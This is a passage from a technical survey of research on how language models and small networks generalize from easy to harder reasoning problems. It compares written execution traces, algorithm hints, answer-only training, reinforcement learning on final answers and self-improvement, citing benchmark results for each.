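The largest published effort of this kind is Code World Model (CWM), a language model with 32 billion parameters. Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, included traces of more than 120 million Python functions in its training. An ellipsis replaces any unchanged value, which keeps the traces compact. Chen, Bucur and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* that adding Python traces raised the CruxEval accuracy of a smaller version, with 8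 billion parameters, from 44.6% to 73.9%. The traces made almost no difference on a benchmark of real software repairs (18.6% without them and 18.4% with them).

Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging code world models*, tested how long CWM can keep track of a program's state. The program has five variables, and each command rearranges all their values at once. With three variables, a command might look like this:

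```
Values:     a=6, b=2, c=8
Command:    a, b, c = b, c, a
Values:     a=2, b=8, c=6
```

At each step, CWM has to copy the next command from the program and then write the new values. Its accuracy fell as programs grew from 8 to 128 commands, and collapsed beyond 64. But when Rahmani supplied the correct command at every step, CWM was still 90% accurate at 128 commands, or about one wrong update in 1,200 if errors are independent. Most failures therefore began when CWM wrote a wrong command, such as one that does not appear in the program, and the values after it could not be right.

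Finding the next item was also a leading source of error on Li and colleagues' coin-flip problems. Writing out the complete state after every step does not solve this problem, because the state does not record which command comes next. Rahmani's commands also look very similar, which probably makes the next one harder to find.

In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026), transformers did not reliably learn to track the state of programs that rearrange values, even when the training text revealed the state often, while a type of recurrent network learned the task from occasional reveals and generalized. CWM's better state updates may be due to its size and the millions of traces it trained on earlier.

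CWM had two other weaknesses on ordinary code. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, it gave a wrong answer in 4.5% of cases and no answer in another 4.1% because the trace reached the limit of about 8,000 tokens. Nearly half of the failures therefore came from the length limit, which can stop a trace even when every step is correct.

The model's other weakness was strings. When Rahmani chained string functions together, accuracy fell from 75% for two functions to 25% for five. The model was 95.3% accurate on the individual functions, so it would have scored about 79% on chains of five if its errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the gap to tokenization, since the same characters can become different tokens depending on the surrounding text. The model made no errors on chains of five functions on numbers, lists and other types, although each type had only ten test cases.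 How reliably a model executes a step can therefore depend on how the data is represented, even when the program has the same structure.

### The same program with a longer run

Chen and colleagues tested seven settings of current models on 371 Python and C++ programs, without tools or code execution. Each program had a shorter and a longer input. In one example, the shorter input takes five passes through a loop and the longer one takes 1,002. When it could reason at length first, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol correctly predicted the final output for 93.0% of the shorter runs and 77.0% of the longer ones. With minimal reasoning, it scored 46.2% and 32.9%.

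Reasoning raised accuracy on both shorter and longer runs, and the model kept 83% of its accuracy on the longer ones, compared with 71% with minimal reasoning. Predicting the values of variables at a point inside the loop was harder still, and the same model scored 65.5% with full reasoning. But the models' training data are unknown, and reasoning is not the same as a supervised trace. The researchers also caution that a longer input can change the branches, values and output as well as the number of steps.

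Newer models may handle some of this better. *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) compares models' accuracy on programs that make different numbers of decisions before producing an output. Accuracy generally fell as the number of decisions rose, with a sharp drop by three, but Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy did not decline.

Results on a different task, deciding whether a program violates a given property, suggest that trace training itself slows the decline. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), the base model detected 80.8% of violations in programs of up to 25 lines and 30.4% in programs of 101 to 200 lines. After further training on traces of bugs, and with reasoning turned on, it detected 91.7% and 57.1%. Its detection rate on the longer programs was therefore 62% of its rate on the shorter ones, up from 38%.

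Part of this gain may come from the model reporting violations more often in general, since training on bug traces modestly lowered accuracy on programs without bugs. Length here is also measured in lines of code, not executed steps, and the trained model is compared with an untrained base model rather than one trained on the same programs with answers only.

### Hints for classical algorithms

A separate line of research, neural algorithmic reasoning, trains networks to imitate algorithms for sorting, searching and finding shortest paths. Many of these networks are graph networks, in which each item is a node with its own vector. In every round, each node updates its vector with information from the nodes connected to it. Researchers also train the networks to predict the algorithm's intermediate states, which they call hints. Hints label what the network computes in each round, so they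 resemble the labelled hidden states of Altabaa and colleagues more than a written scratchpad.

The standard test is the CLRS benchmark, whose name comes from the initials of the four authors of a well-known algorithms textbook. It supplies inputs, hints and correct outputs for classical algorithms, with small inputs for training and larger ones for testing. For insertion sort, which places one number at a time among those already sorted, simplified hints might look like this:

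```
Input:              3 1 4 2
After placing 1:    1 3 4 2
After placing 4:    1 3 4 2
After placing 2:    1 2 3 4
```

Hints alone have not solved easy-to-hard transfer. Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, describe a significant drop in accuracy when existing networks are given larger inputs than they were trained on. To reduce this drop, they use the fact that many different inputs lead to the same next step. For example, when insertion sort is about to place a 4, the next step is the same whether the last number in the list is 2 or 9, and adding ten more numbers to the end would not change it.

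They generate such variations from the algorithm's recorded steps and train the network to make the same prediction for all of them. This improved results on the larger CLRS inputs by a factor of up to three. The method addresses a problem that Anil and colleagues found in their parity models, where irrelevant bits disrupted each update. Besides providing a target to copy, the steps show which parts of the input the next step can ignore. However, both networks in the comparison have access to the steps, so it doesn't show how a network trained only on answers would do.

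Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, trained networks on inputs and final outputs alone. Across CLRS tasks, their method was competitive with its counterpart trained on intermediate steps, and it set new records on several, with a large improvement on sorting. They also changed the architecture and added a training objective that constrains the intermediate computations without revealing the algorithm's steps. A network can therefore do well without being trained on the steps, but removing them was not the only cause of the improvement.

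Sorting shows how hints can hold a network back. Insertion sort is sequential, so one misplaced number can disrupt every later insertion. Sorting 10 numbers takes up to 45 comparisons, and sorting 40 takes up to 780. A network trained on insertion sort's hints has to reproduce its steps in order, even if it carries out the individual steps poorly.

A graph network could instead find each number's place by counting how many others are smaller. For 3 1 4 2, the counts are 2, 0, 3 and 1, which give the positions in the sorted list. If every node is connected to every other, this takes one round for any number of items, and a mistake about one number does not affect the rest. Training only on answers leaves the network free to find such a method, while training with hints for insertion sort penalizes it for skipping the intermediate orders.

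The improvement on sorting fits this explanation, though it doesn't establish that the networks count. A parallel method such as counting can also fail on larger inputs. With 10 numbers in training, no count exceeds 9, and the parity models that relied on counting failed on counts they hadn't been trained on. Hints should be more useful for an algorithm such as depth-first search, where each move depends on the nodes already visited and there is no equally simple shortcut.

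## Do the findings hold for pretrained models and problems in ordinary language?

Most of the controlled experiments use small networks trained from scratch on artificial symbols. A pretrained language model has already processed long texts, which include late positions and distant tokens, and it may be able to carry out simple procedures before fine-tuning. Both differences could make short traces more useful.

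It is unclear how much pretraining helps by itself. Anil and colleagues often saw little difference in their early tests, but *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) found a benefit with SmolLM-360M, a small model pretrained on text and code. After fine-tuning, copies saved later in pretraining did better on longer synthetic problems than copies saved earlier. In the maze task, all the node symbols were new to the model, so familiarity with that kind of input can't explain the result there.

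### Coin flips and short worked examples

A clearer early success came from prompting, which puts worked examples in the model's input and leaves its weights unchanged. In 2022, Anil and colleagues gave a LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters a few solved coin-flip problems, followed by a longer one to solve. A problem with three flips looks roughly like this:

```
Problem:  The coin is heads up. (3) Then Ana flips. (2) Then Ben
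          doesn't flip. (1) Then Cleo flips. Is it still heads up?
Trace:    Coin starts heads up. (3) After Ana flips, coin becomes
          tails. (2) Ben doesn't flip, so coin stays tails.
          (1) After Cleo flips, coin becomes heads.
```

In one case, a model given examples of this length wrote a correct 20-step trace. Accuracy at 20 flips was substantial but not near-perfect. Larger models did better with this method, but not when they were fine-tuned on traces. When the examples showed only the answers, models did poorly on both short and long problems.

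The numbers count down to 1, so they also show the model when to stop. But counting up instead made no significant difference, so the countdown probably wasn't essential.

Ordinary fine-tuning on coin-flip traces improved accuracy on shorter problems, but on the longest ones it did worse than prompting alone. Anil and colleagues avoided this loss by including worked examples in the input during fine-tuning as well. The resulting model beat prompting alone both within and beyond the range of lengths used in training.

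The same method helped little on variable assignment. The researchers suggest that the results differed because of what the model could do before fine-tuning. It could already extend a coin-flip trace to longer problems, so fine-tuning only had to make the individual steps more reliable. It was much weaker at variable assignment and had to learn it from the fine-tuning data, which led to the usual failures on longer programs.

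The hypothesis also fits this method's failure with the synthetic prompt style, which the model handled poorly from the start. However, changing the style also changed how easily the model could match each step to its flip. Two tasks and one such check are not enough to separate the effect of prior ability from that of the trace's format, and Anil and colleagues left a more rigorous test to later work.

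### Word problems from a generator

Researchers also rarely know whether a pretrained model has already seen longer problems of the same kind. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this by training models from scratch on English word problems from iGSM, a generator they designed. They trained one group of models on problems with up to 15 operations and tested it on problems with 20 to 23. They trained another group on problems with up to 21 operations and tested it on problems with 28 to 32.

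All the training solutions contained written steps, so the experiment offers no comparison with answer-only training. Puduppully and colleagues came closer to one when they repeated the 15-operation experiment in 2026. They trained some models on correct traces, some on traces with part of the text shuffled, and some on traces from unrelated problems. The table shows results for models with 12 layers:

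| Training traces | 15 operations | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (Ye and colleagues) | 99.3% | 92.0% | 88.9% | 84.2% | 77.9% |
| Correct (Puduppully and colleagues) | 98.8% | 83.3% | 77.8% | 67.8% | 58.0% |
| 10% shuffled | 98.5% | 83.9% | 78.5% | 69.6% | 60.1% |
| 30% shuffled | 74.9% | 43.5% | 37.3% | 31.2% | 27.8% |
| From unrelated problems | 19.9% | 16.5% | 16.9% | 16.8% | 17.4% |

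The first row is higher partly because Ye and colleagues report the best of four results, from two training runs and two ways of generating text. But their score is stricter, since it requires the whole solution to be correct, while the scores in the other rows depend only on the final answer.

Both groups found that models trained on written steps for easy problems could also solve harder ones. Hard examples were also rare within the trained range, since the generator favours short problems and only about one in nine had more than ten operations. But accuracy fell much faster than a constant error rate would predict. At the error rate Ye and colleagues' model had on 15 operations, it would have solved about 99% of the 23-operation problems, but it solved 78%.

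The models trained on unrelated traces solved nearly all problems with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven. At 15 operations, their accuracy was close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Correct steps therefore mattered a great deal for learning the longer problems in the trained range. The comparison provides little evidence about transfer, because these models had almost no skill at 15 operations to carry over to 20.

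Unrelated traces harmed small models much less in the maze experiments than on iGSM. The answer to a maze problem itself labels many steps, while an iGSM answer is a single number. This fits the idea that a model needs labels for sub-results somewhere in the target, though not necessarily in a valid trace. With 10% shuffling, none of the generated traces passed the checking program, yet accuracy was as good as with clean traces.

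Ye and colleagues also found that a model that writes out its steps still has to do some computation internally. Before each step, it has to choose a quantity that is relevant to the question and ready to compute, and the written steps don't include the reasoning behind this choice. On the harder set, with the question after the facts, a 20-layer model solved 87.4% of the 32-operation problems, while a 4-layer model with about twice as many parameters solved 27.3%. At 21 operations, the 20-layer model solved 99.8% and the 4-layer model solved 71.7%.

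To study the hidden planning, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the network's hidden states which quantities the solution would need. At the end of the question, before the model had written anything, the classifier was right 99.8% of the time on 15-operation problems and 94.7% on 23-operation problems. Some of the failures on longer problems may therefore begin before the model writes its first step. Ye and colleagues expect that models would need fewer layers if they also wrote out their planning.

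*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) added 500,000 iGSM problems with up to ten operations to the training data of OLMo-2-1B, an ordinary language model with about 1 billion parameters. The researchers report that the model generalized to harder problems and give an example with 11 operations. That is only one operation beyond the trained range, so it is weaker evidence than the tests at 20 to 23.

### Long runs of simple steps

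Word problems require a model to plan as well as calculate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* removes the planning to measure how many simple steps pretrained models can carry out. Each prompt contains a dictionary that assigns whole numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

When answering directly, nearly all the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet by the 15th turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no extra knowledge. Small gains in reliability matter here because, at a constant error rate, raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% per step lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with the same 50% success rate.

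However, the error rate rose. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so the longer context did some harm. It fell further as the share of errors increased. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame the effect of longer context but not the effect of earlier errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) also changed earlier parts of a model's answer and found separate effects of length and of earlier mistakes.

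Removing old turns from the context, much as the inductive scratchpad removes old states, reduced the harm from earlier errors. Qwen3 models with thinking enabled, which write a long trace before each answer, were unaffected even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their traces did not refer to those answers, and the software removed the traces of earlier turns.

This resistance to errors does not seem to hold on all tasks. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested reasoning models on competition mathematics and other problems. With errors in the context, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 66.2% to 25.0% on one set of mathematics problems and from 77.3% to 62.6% on a number puzzle. The effect varied widely, and Qwen3-8B improved on one set of problems. A model may be able to ignore an old total more easily than a mistaken argument about the problem it is solving.

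Some steps also become unreliable sooner than others. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Qwen3-8B processed 400 records in a row with thinking turned off and its own answers fed back to it. Without irrelevant text between records, its step counter, which only required updating the last number, was correct in all 8,000 steps across 20 runs. Recognising records it had seen earlier required searching an ever longer history, and its error rate on this task rose from 0.19% per relevant step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

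*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a written trace, large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With thinking, the 2025 results were 2,176 additions for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Written steps can clearly help a pretrained model complete a long calculation. But numbers can be added in any order or in groups, so these figures may overstate how far the models would get on a task where each step depends on the last.

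### Generated problems in 2026

Answer-only fine-tuning still generalizes poorly in at least one recent pretrained model. *SanSi* (2026) describes tests on two tasks, one about swapping objects and one about "liar chains", in which each person says that another is lying or telling the truth. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer in a single pass, using problems with up to eight dependent steps. On both tasks, its accuracy stayed above 75% only up to three steps. Even with four times as much training, it did no better than chance on problems with more than eight steps. The experiment did not include a version with written steps for comparison.

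*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) has the most informative recent test of models that write long traces. Prolog is a programming language made of facts and rules, such as "p is true of X and Y if q is true of Y and X". The model has to decide whether a statement follows from the program. Half of the statements do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

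Eight reasoning models were almost perfect on shallow problems, but most approached chance once the proof was more than ten levels deep. GPT-5.5 did best, with high accuracy up to depth 16 and 67% at depth 20. Claude Opus 4.7 did about as well until depth 12 but was near chance at depth 22. Newer releases may do better.

Depth understates how much work these problems take. Most rules have several conditions, and each may need its own proof. The program contains only facts and rules that the proof uses, and its median length grows from about 2,500 tokens at depth 10 to 62,000 at depth 22. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens, so they had little room to work through the largest programs in full. This limit doesn't fully explain the decline, because most models' traces stopped growing as the problems got deeper.

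To separate depth from input length, the researchers asked four open models questions of different depths about the same programs:

| Depth | Accuracy when programs grow with depth | Median tokens | Accuracy on programs of about 2,600 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 133 | 85.5% |
| 4 | 97.8% | 351 | 77.3% |
| 8 | 84.3% | 1,329 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 69.8% | 2,543 | 68.3% |

A longer program lowered accuracy by about 14 points even at depth 0, where the model only has to check whether a fact is present. Going from depth 0 to 10 in the same program lowered it by another 17 points. Program length and depth therefore both affect accuracy in pretrained models, as they did in small ones. Deeper questions also use more of the program, so the 17-point drop reflects the total number of steps as well as the length of the longest chain.

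As the proofs got deeper, several models answered "unprovable" more often, which is right half the time without any proof. GPT-5.5 gave this answer correctly 84 times at depth 22, but only 34 of its reasoning summaries correctly named the missing fact. This count comes from an automated check, which the researchers verified by hand for a tenth of the problems. OpenAI doesn't release the full traces, so the summaries may leave out some of the reasoning.

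Models also do worse on other generated tests as problems get deeper, but the point at which they decline varies widely. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026), all six general-purpose models got worse on logic problems as depth rose from 4 to 32, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, solved 40% at depth 28. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (2026) tested five models, some older, on three kinds of sequential problem. A Claude model made its first mistake after about 18 steps on average on one kind and about four on another. The number of steps a model can handle therefore depends on the task.

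Models can avoid much of the decline by writing a program and running it. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two frontier models got about 1% of the deepest problems right without tools and 88% with them. This changes the task, since software carries out the steps exactly. The model must still set up the calculation correctly and may have to coordinate many tool calls. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) presents a run of 196 dependent tool calls as evidence that errors need not ruin a long chain. The calls computed MD5, an algorithm that turns data into a short fingerprint.

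### What tests of released models leave unknown

These tests can't establish easy-to-hard transfer in the strict sense, because the longest similar problem in the training data is unknown. A model that solves a proof of depth 16 may have trained on proofs of depth 30. Ye and colleagues raise the same objection to earlier work with pretrained models, which may have learned from other tasks how to handle long inputs.

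The kind of supervision is unknown too. Developers may train on written solutions, reward correct final answers, or do both. Turning reasoning off shows what a model loses when it can't write steps at test time, but both settings use weights from the same training. The gap between six additions and hundreds is therefore evidence that writing out the computation helps, but it doesn't show whether training required labels for the steps.

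Differences between released models are just as hard to interpret. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning on the same family of problems matched Qwen3.5-397B-A17B's score of 40% at depth 28. Unreported training on similar puzzles could therefore affect scores more than a hundredfold difference in size does.

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by controlling the training themselves. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) varies each stage of training and tests the model on problems with more operations than it has practised. A simpler method is to fine-tune copies of one pretrained model with and without intermediate steps. Liang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, and fine-tuning with steps gave much better accuracy on longer problems. But Qwen's earlier training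 probably included many worked solutions, so even the copy fine-tuned only on answers had probably learned from them.

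## Can a model reach harder instances without step labels?

A pretrained model that can already write steps may not need anyone to supply correct ones. In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model attempts a problem several times and learns from the attempts that reach the right answer. In self-improvement, it solves problems slightly harder than those it has practised and trains on its own solutions. Both methods still need some correct answers, and their success depends heavily on what the model can do at the start.

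### How a reward for the answer trains the steps

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own trace and a program scores the result. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, use a common version called GRPO, in which the model makes several attempts at the same problem. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score is:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

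Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose two of eight attempts are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The right attempts then score +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight fail, every score is 0 and the group provides no useful signal. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts would get a useful signal from fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

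The score applies to the whole attempt, so training also makes any bad steps in a successful attempt more likely. But the model trains on continuing its own text, including its mistakes, which teacher forcing doesn't allow.

### Why easy chains are necessary

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, study when this kind of training leads to a correct procedure. Each problem contains two separate chains of n nodes, with their connections in any order, followed by a starting node. The model writes one node after another until it reaches the end of either chain. It earns a reward of 1 if this is the end of the chain it started on, and 0 otherwise. Here is a small example that starts at b:

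```
Chains:    a → b → c → d        p → q → r → s
Input:     q>r  a>b  r>s  c>d  p>q  b>c  b

Output     Reward
c d        1        follows the chain
c b c d    1        goes back and repeats a step
q c d      1        jumps to the other chain and back
c r s      0        jumps and stays there
```

The reward doesn't favour the first output over the next two, but Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that a one-layer transformer learns to follow the chain if enough training problems start near the chain's end. The model must begin with a slight preference for moving forward rather than backward.

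Easy problems matter because, on long chains, a better policy earns almost the same average reward as a worse one. Any jump between chains leaves the model with an even chance of earning the reward. Suppose the model has a 20% chance of jumping at each step and otherwise moves forward. From two steps away, it reaches the end without a jump in 64% of attempts, and its average reward is 0.82. From 20 steps away, it almost always jumps at least once, and its average reward is 0.506. Reducing the chance of a jump to 19% would raise the average reward by 0.008 at two steps, 0.0016 at 20 and only 0.000006 at 50.

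If a share c of the training problems start within a fixed distance of the end, the training time needed is at most on the order of:

n² / (c · ε²)

Here ε is the highest acceptable chance that any one step is not forward. The proof also requires the other training problems to start far from the end, but experiments succeed without this condition. If every training problem starts at least a fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, the model's behaviour barely changes until training time is exponential in n.

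These theorems don't contradict the barrier for unlabeled scratchpads, because the answer to a problem that starts near the end depends on only a few connections, however long the chains are. The guarantee for longer problems applies only to each step separately, so the model needs an ε of about 1/n or less to follow a chain of n nodes to the end reliably. The bound on training time then grows as n⁴.

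### From four steps to eleven

In one experiment, Ran-Milo and colleagues used chains of 12 nodes and trained only on problems that start one to four steps from the end. They then tested the model on three ranges of distance:

| Steps to the end in test problems | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (training range) | 100% |
| 1 to 8 | 100% |
| 1 to 11 | 100% |

The model also followed the chain directly in every case. Its weights started close to zero, and it trained on one million problems with no step labels, so this is clearly easy-to-hard transfer from answers alone.

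However, the setting removes several common causes of failure. Every problem has 22 connections, so the input doesn't grow with the number of steps. The model has no positional encoding, and each connection is a single token. The software ends the output when the model reaches the end of either chain, so the model never has to decide when to stop. The supervised model that failed to go from six steps to twelve on the cycle task also had inputs of constant size, but it had none of these other advantages. Ran-Milo and colleagues did not train a model with step labels on their chains, so their result doesn't show that rewards work better than labels.

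### Easy problems for language models

The same group also trained two pretrained language models with about 3 billion parameters each. The problems are shuffled equations such as x₄ = x₅ + x₇ − 1, with all arithmetic modulo 2. Each problem has 15 variables, and its depth is the longest chain of equations that leads to the requested value. The reward depends on the answer and the output format. These are the accuracies on problems of depth 14:

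| Depth of training problems | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 14 only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| 1 to 14 | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| 1 to 9 | 91.6% | 98.6% |

The models trained only on the hardest problems did little better than guessing between the two possible answers, 0 and 1. Models trained only on problems up to depth 9 solved nearly all the test problems. However, a problem of depth 9 can involve all 15 variables, so the number of calculations may have increased less than the depth.

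Training on three levels of difficulty that included easy problems worked substantially better than training on three hard levels, so the benefit did not come just from variety. But training only on very simple problems also failed, and Ran-Milo and colleagues leave open which mix is sufficient.

### What the model must already be able to do

Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning extends abilities more easily than it creates them. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a model applies four string functions in a row. After a supervised warm-up on combinations of functions, it solved about 40% of the problems, and reinforcement learning raised this to about 50%. A model trained with reinforcement learning but no warm-up solved less than 3%, even with twice as many training tokens.

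The warm-up may need to include only the simplest combinations of skills. *Select and Improve* (2026) tests problems that link several algebra exercises. When supervised training included two-part problems, reinforcement learning greatly improved results on problems with three to five parts. Without them, reinforcement learning did not improve results, even though the model could solve the individual exercises. The researchers note that this conflicts with earlier evidence that rewards can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

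*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds that practice on separate skills doesn't reliably transfer to tasks that combine them. The models were trained on problems of length 5 to 10 and tested on lengths up to 30. A short version of the whole task is therefore a more useful easy example than one isolated part of it.

A small number of long demonstrations can also help reinforcement learning get started, which reduces the number of step labels needed but doesn't eliminate them. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) studies parity with a mixture of short and long demonstrations. For a simplified linear model, the researchers prove that supervised training followed by reinforcement learning is efficient as long as the share of long demonstrations isn't exponentially small in the number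 of bits.

Ran-Milo and colleagues tested such a case with a 100-million-parameter model already trained on traces of two to ten operations. After reinforcement learning on problems of 10 to 17 operations, it solved 78.7% of 20-operation problems, compared with 43.2% after training on 20-operation problems alone. A problem counted as solved if any of 128 attempts was right, which is a much more lenient standard than ordinary accuracy.

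A problem's difficulty depends on its structure as well as its size. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used Countdown, a game in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Models trained with reinforcement learning generalized to games with more numbers and to expressions of unfamiliar shapes. But they learned balanced expressions, such as (8 + 2) × (7 − 4), before deep, unbalanced ones. They remained weak on expressions such as 9 − (2 × (7 − 4)), where most of the operations are on the right. The part to calculate first is written last, which may make these expressions harder to plan from left to right.

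### Training on the model's own solutions

Reinforcement learning needs a way to check the answer to every training problem. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Cai and colleagues avoid this for harder problems with the following loop:

1. Train a model on easy problems with correct solutions.
2. Generate problems one level harder, usually 50,000 of them, and let the model solve them.
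3. Remove solutions that are likely to be wrong.
4. Continue training on the original data and the model's own solutions, with half the examples from the newest set.
5. Repeat with harder problems.

The method works only if the model is already fairly accurate one level beyond its training. Most of the experiments used a transformer with 14 million parameters and no positional encoding:

| Task | Correct solutions supplied up to | Generalized to | Filter |
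|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, digits reversed | 16 digits | 100 digits | None |
| Copying strings | 10 digits | Over 120 digits | None |
| Addition, digits in the usual order | 10 digits | 70 digits | Length |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 × 5 digits | 9 × 9 digits | Length and majority vote |
| Paths through mazes of 30 nodes | 9 hops | 30 hops | Majority vote |

Without a filter, mistakes in one round lower accuracy in the next, which produces more mistakes. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Unfiltered training collapsed on addition in the usual order and on mazes. On multiplication, it reached only 13.7% accuracy at 6 × 6 digits after seven rounds.

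The length filter works because wrong solutions to harder problems are often too short, with missing digits or steps. For multiplication, it removes any solution more than ten tokens shorter than the longest in its batch. Majority voting compares the outputs of models trained from different random starting points. Five models averaged 31% accuracy on 5 × 6 multiplication, but when at least four of them gave the same output, that output was right 93.3% of the time.

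Voting discards many problems when accuracy is low. If the five models made independent errors, only about 3.5% of problems would have four correct outputs. Voting also can't remove a mistake that most of the models share, and they could share one if the easy data leave out part of the rule. But on mazes, voting worked about as well as a program that checked each path.

When Lee and colleagues deliberately added wrong answers to the loop's training data, models could still learn harder problems if the mistakes were rare enough, and models in later rounds tolerated more of them. The models did not correct the particular mistakes in their training data, and became more likely to repeat them.

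Addition and copying were the only tasks on which self-improvement took the model far beyond its training without labelled steps. For multiplication, the original data included written steps, and Lee and colleagues report that training without them transfers too poorly for self-improvement to work. In the mazes, the answer itself lists every step.

Someone also has to choose how quickly the problems get harder. For multiplication, moving straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 digits worked poorly, so the researchers lengthened one number at a time. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 in 19 rounds instead of 41. For copying and reversed addition, the faster schedules used only lengths at which the model had scored over 99% on a test set. Measuring that score requires correct answers to the harder problems.

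### Traces and rewards on the same problems

Lin and colleagues provide one of the closest comparisons of all three kinds of training. In their card game, the model uses each of four numbers once to make 24, as in 1 × 2 × 3 × 4. The harder tests include numbers from 14 to 19 or a fifth card. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, training uses a 6 × 6 grid with one box, and the hardest test uses a 10 × 10 grid with two. These are the success rates with the standard prompts:

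| Model | Training | Cards: training range | Cards: larger numbers | Cards: five cards | Sokoban: training range | Sokoban: hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Answer only | 61% | 2% | 0% | 98% | 19% |
| Qwen | Traces | 95% | 80% | 26% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen | Rewards | 93% | 69% | 22% | 90% | 10% |
| Llama | Answer only | 71% | 2% | 1% | 92% | 8% |
| Llama | Traces | 96% | 80% | 18% | 99% | 24% |
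| Llama | Rewards | 92% | 65% | 37% | 43% | 2% |

In the card game, training on traces and training with rewards both carried over to harder problems far better than answer-only training. The difference between traces and rewards was much smaller, and rewards did better for Llama with five cards. On Sokoban, traces clearly did better than rewards.

The comparison is not fully matched. All the methods start from the same base models, but the reward-trained models first had ten updates on traces, because they could rarely earn a reward without that training. The traces came from a third model, Qwen3-8B, after it had trained on each task with reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues kept only its correct solutions. The trace-trained models therefore benefited from earlier reinforcement learning on a different model, and the comparison doesn't equalize total computation.

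Sokoban is also a poor test of final-answer rewards, because the reward depends on whether each move matches an expert's move, not on whether the model solves the puzzle. The answer-only models learned from the same expert moves, so they too had a label for every step of the plan. The card game is more informative, although its reward gives partial credit for some wrong solutions. The researchers used the test results to choose the best saved version for every method, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high.

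Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, compared traces and rewards on generated word problems of 2 to 20 operations, using the same starting models and training problems:

| Model | Before training | Traces | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.4% | 77.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 13.5% | 77.4% | 85.3% |

Training on traces worked better for the smaller model, while training with rewards worked better for the larger one. This fits the idea that reward training depends more on what a model can already do, though two models are too few to establish a pattern. The scores are averages over the whole test set, so they don't separate out performance on harder problems. In separate results, reward-trained models improved at every level of difficulty, including levels beyond those in training, but Kabra and colleagues don't give the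 same breakdown for models trained on traces.

The reward-trained models also saw three worked solutions in every prompt, so they had some examples of correct steps. Using the same 10,000 problems doesn't equalize computation, because reinforcement learning generates several attempts at each problem.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025) reports that reward-trained models usually transferred better between three types of causal question than models trained on correct traces. The researchers caution that difficulty is not comparable between the types, so this is weak evidence about going from easy to hard problems.

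### What each method costs

The methods differ less in whether they need supervision than in what kind they need:

| Method | Labels | Prior ability | Mix of difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-level supervision | A correct trace for every training problem | Little, if each step is easy to learn | Enough variety to show every case of the rule |
| Rewards for final answers | An answer or automatic check for every training problem | Some success on the training problems | Easy problems are essential, but very easy ones alone may not be enough |
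| Self-improvement | Correct solutions to easy problems, sometimes with steps | High accuracy one level beyond training, or a good filter | A gradual increase in difficulty |

In most synthetic tasks, a program already writes the traces, so reinforcement learning saves little labelling and requires the model to generate much more text. In the Qwen experiment of Ran-Milo and colleagues, 800 updates used about 410,000 attempts of up to 1,024 tokens each. Self-improvement can also take a lot of compute, since majority voting on multiplication requires training five models through dozens of rounds.

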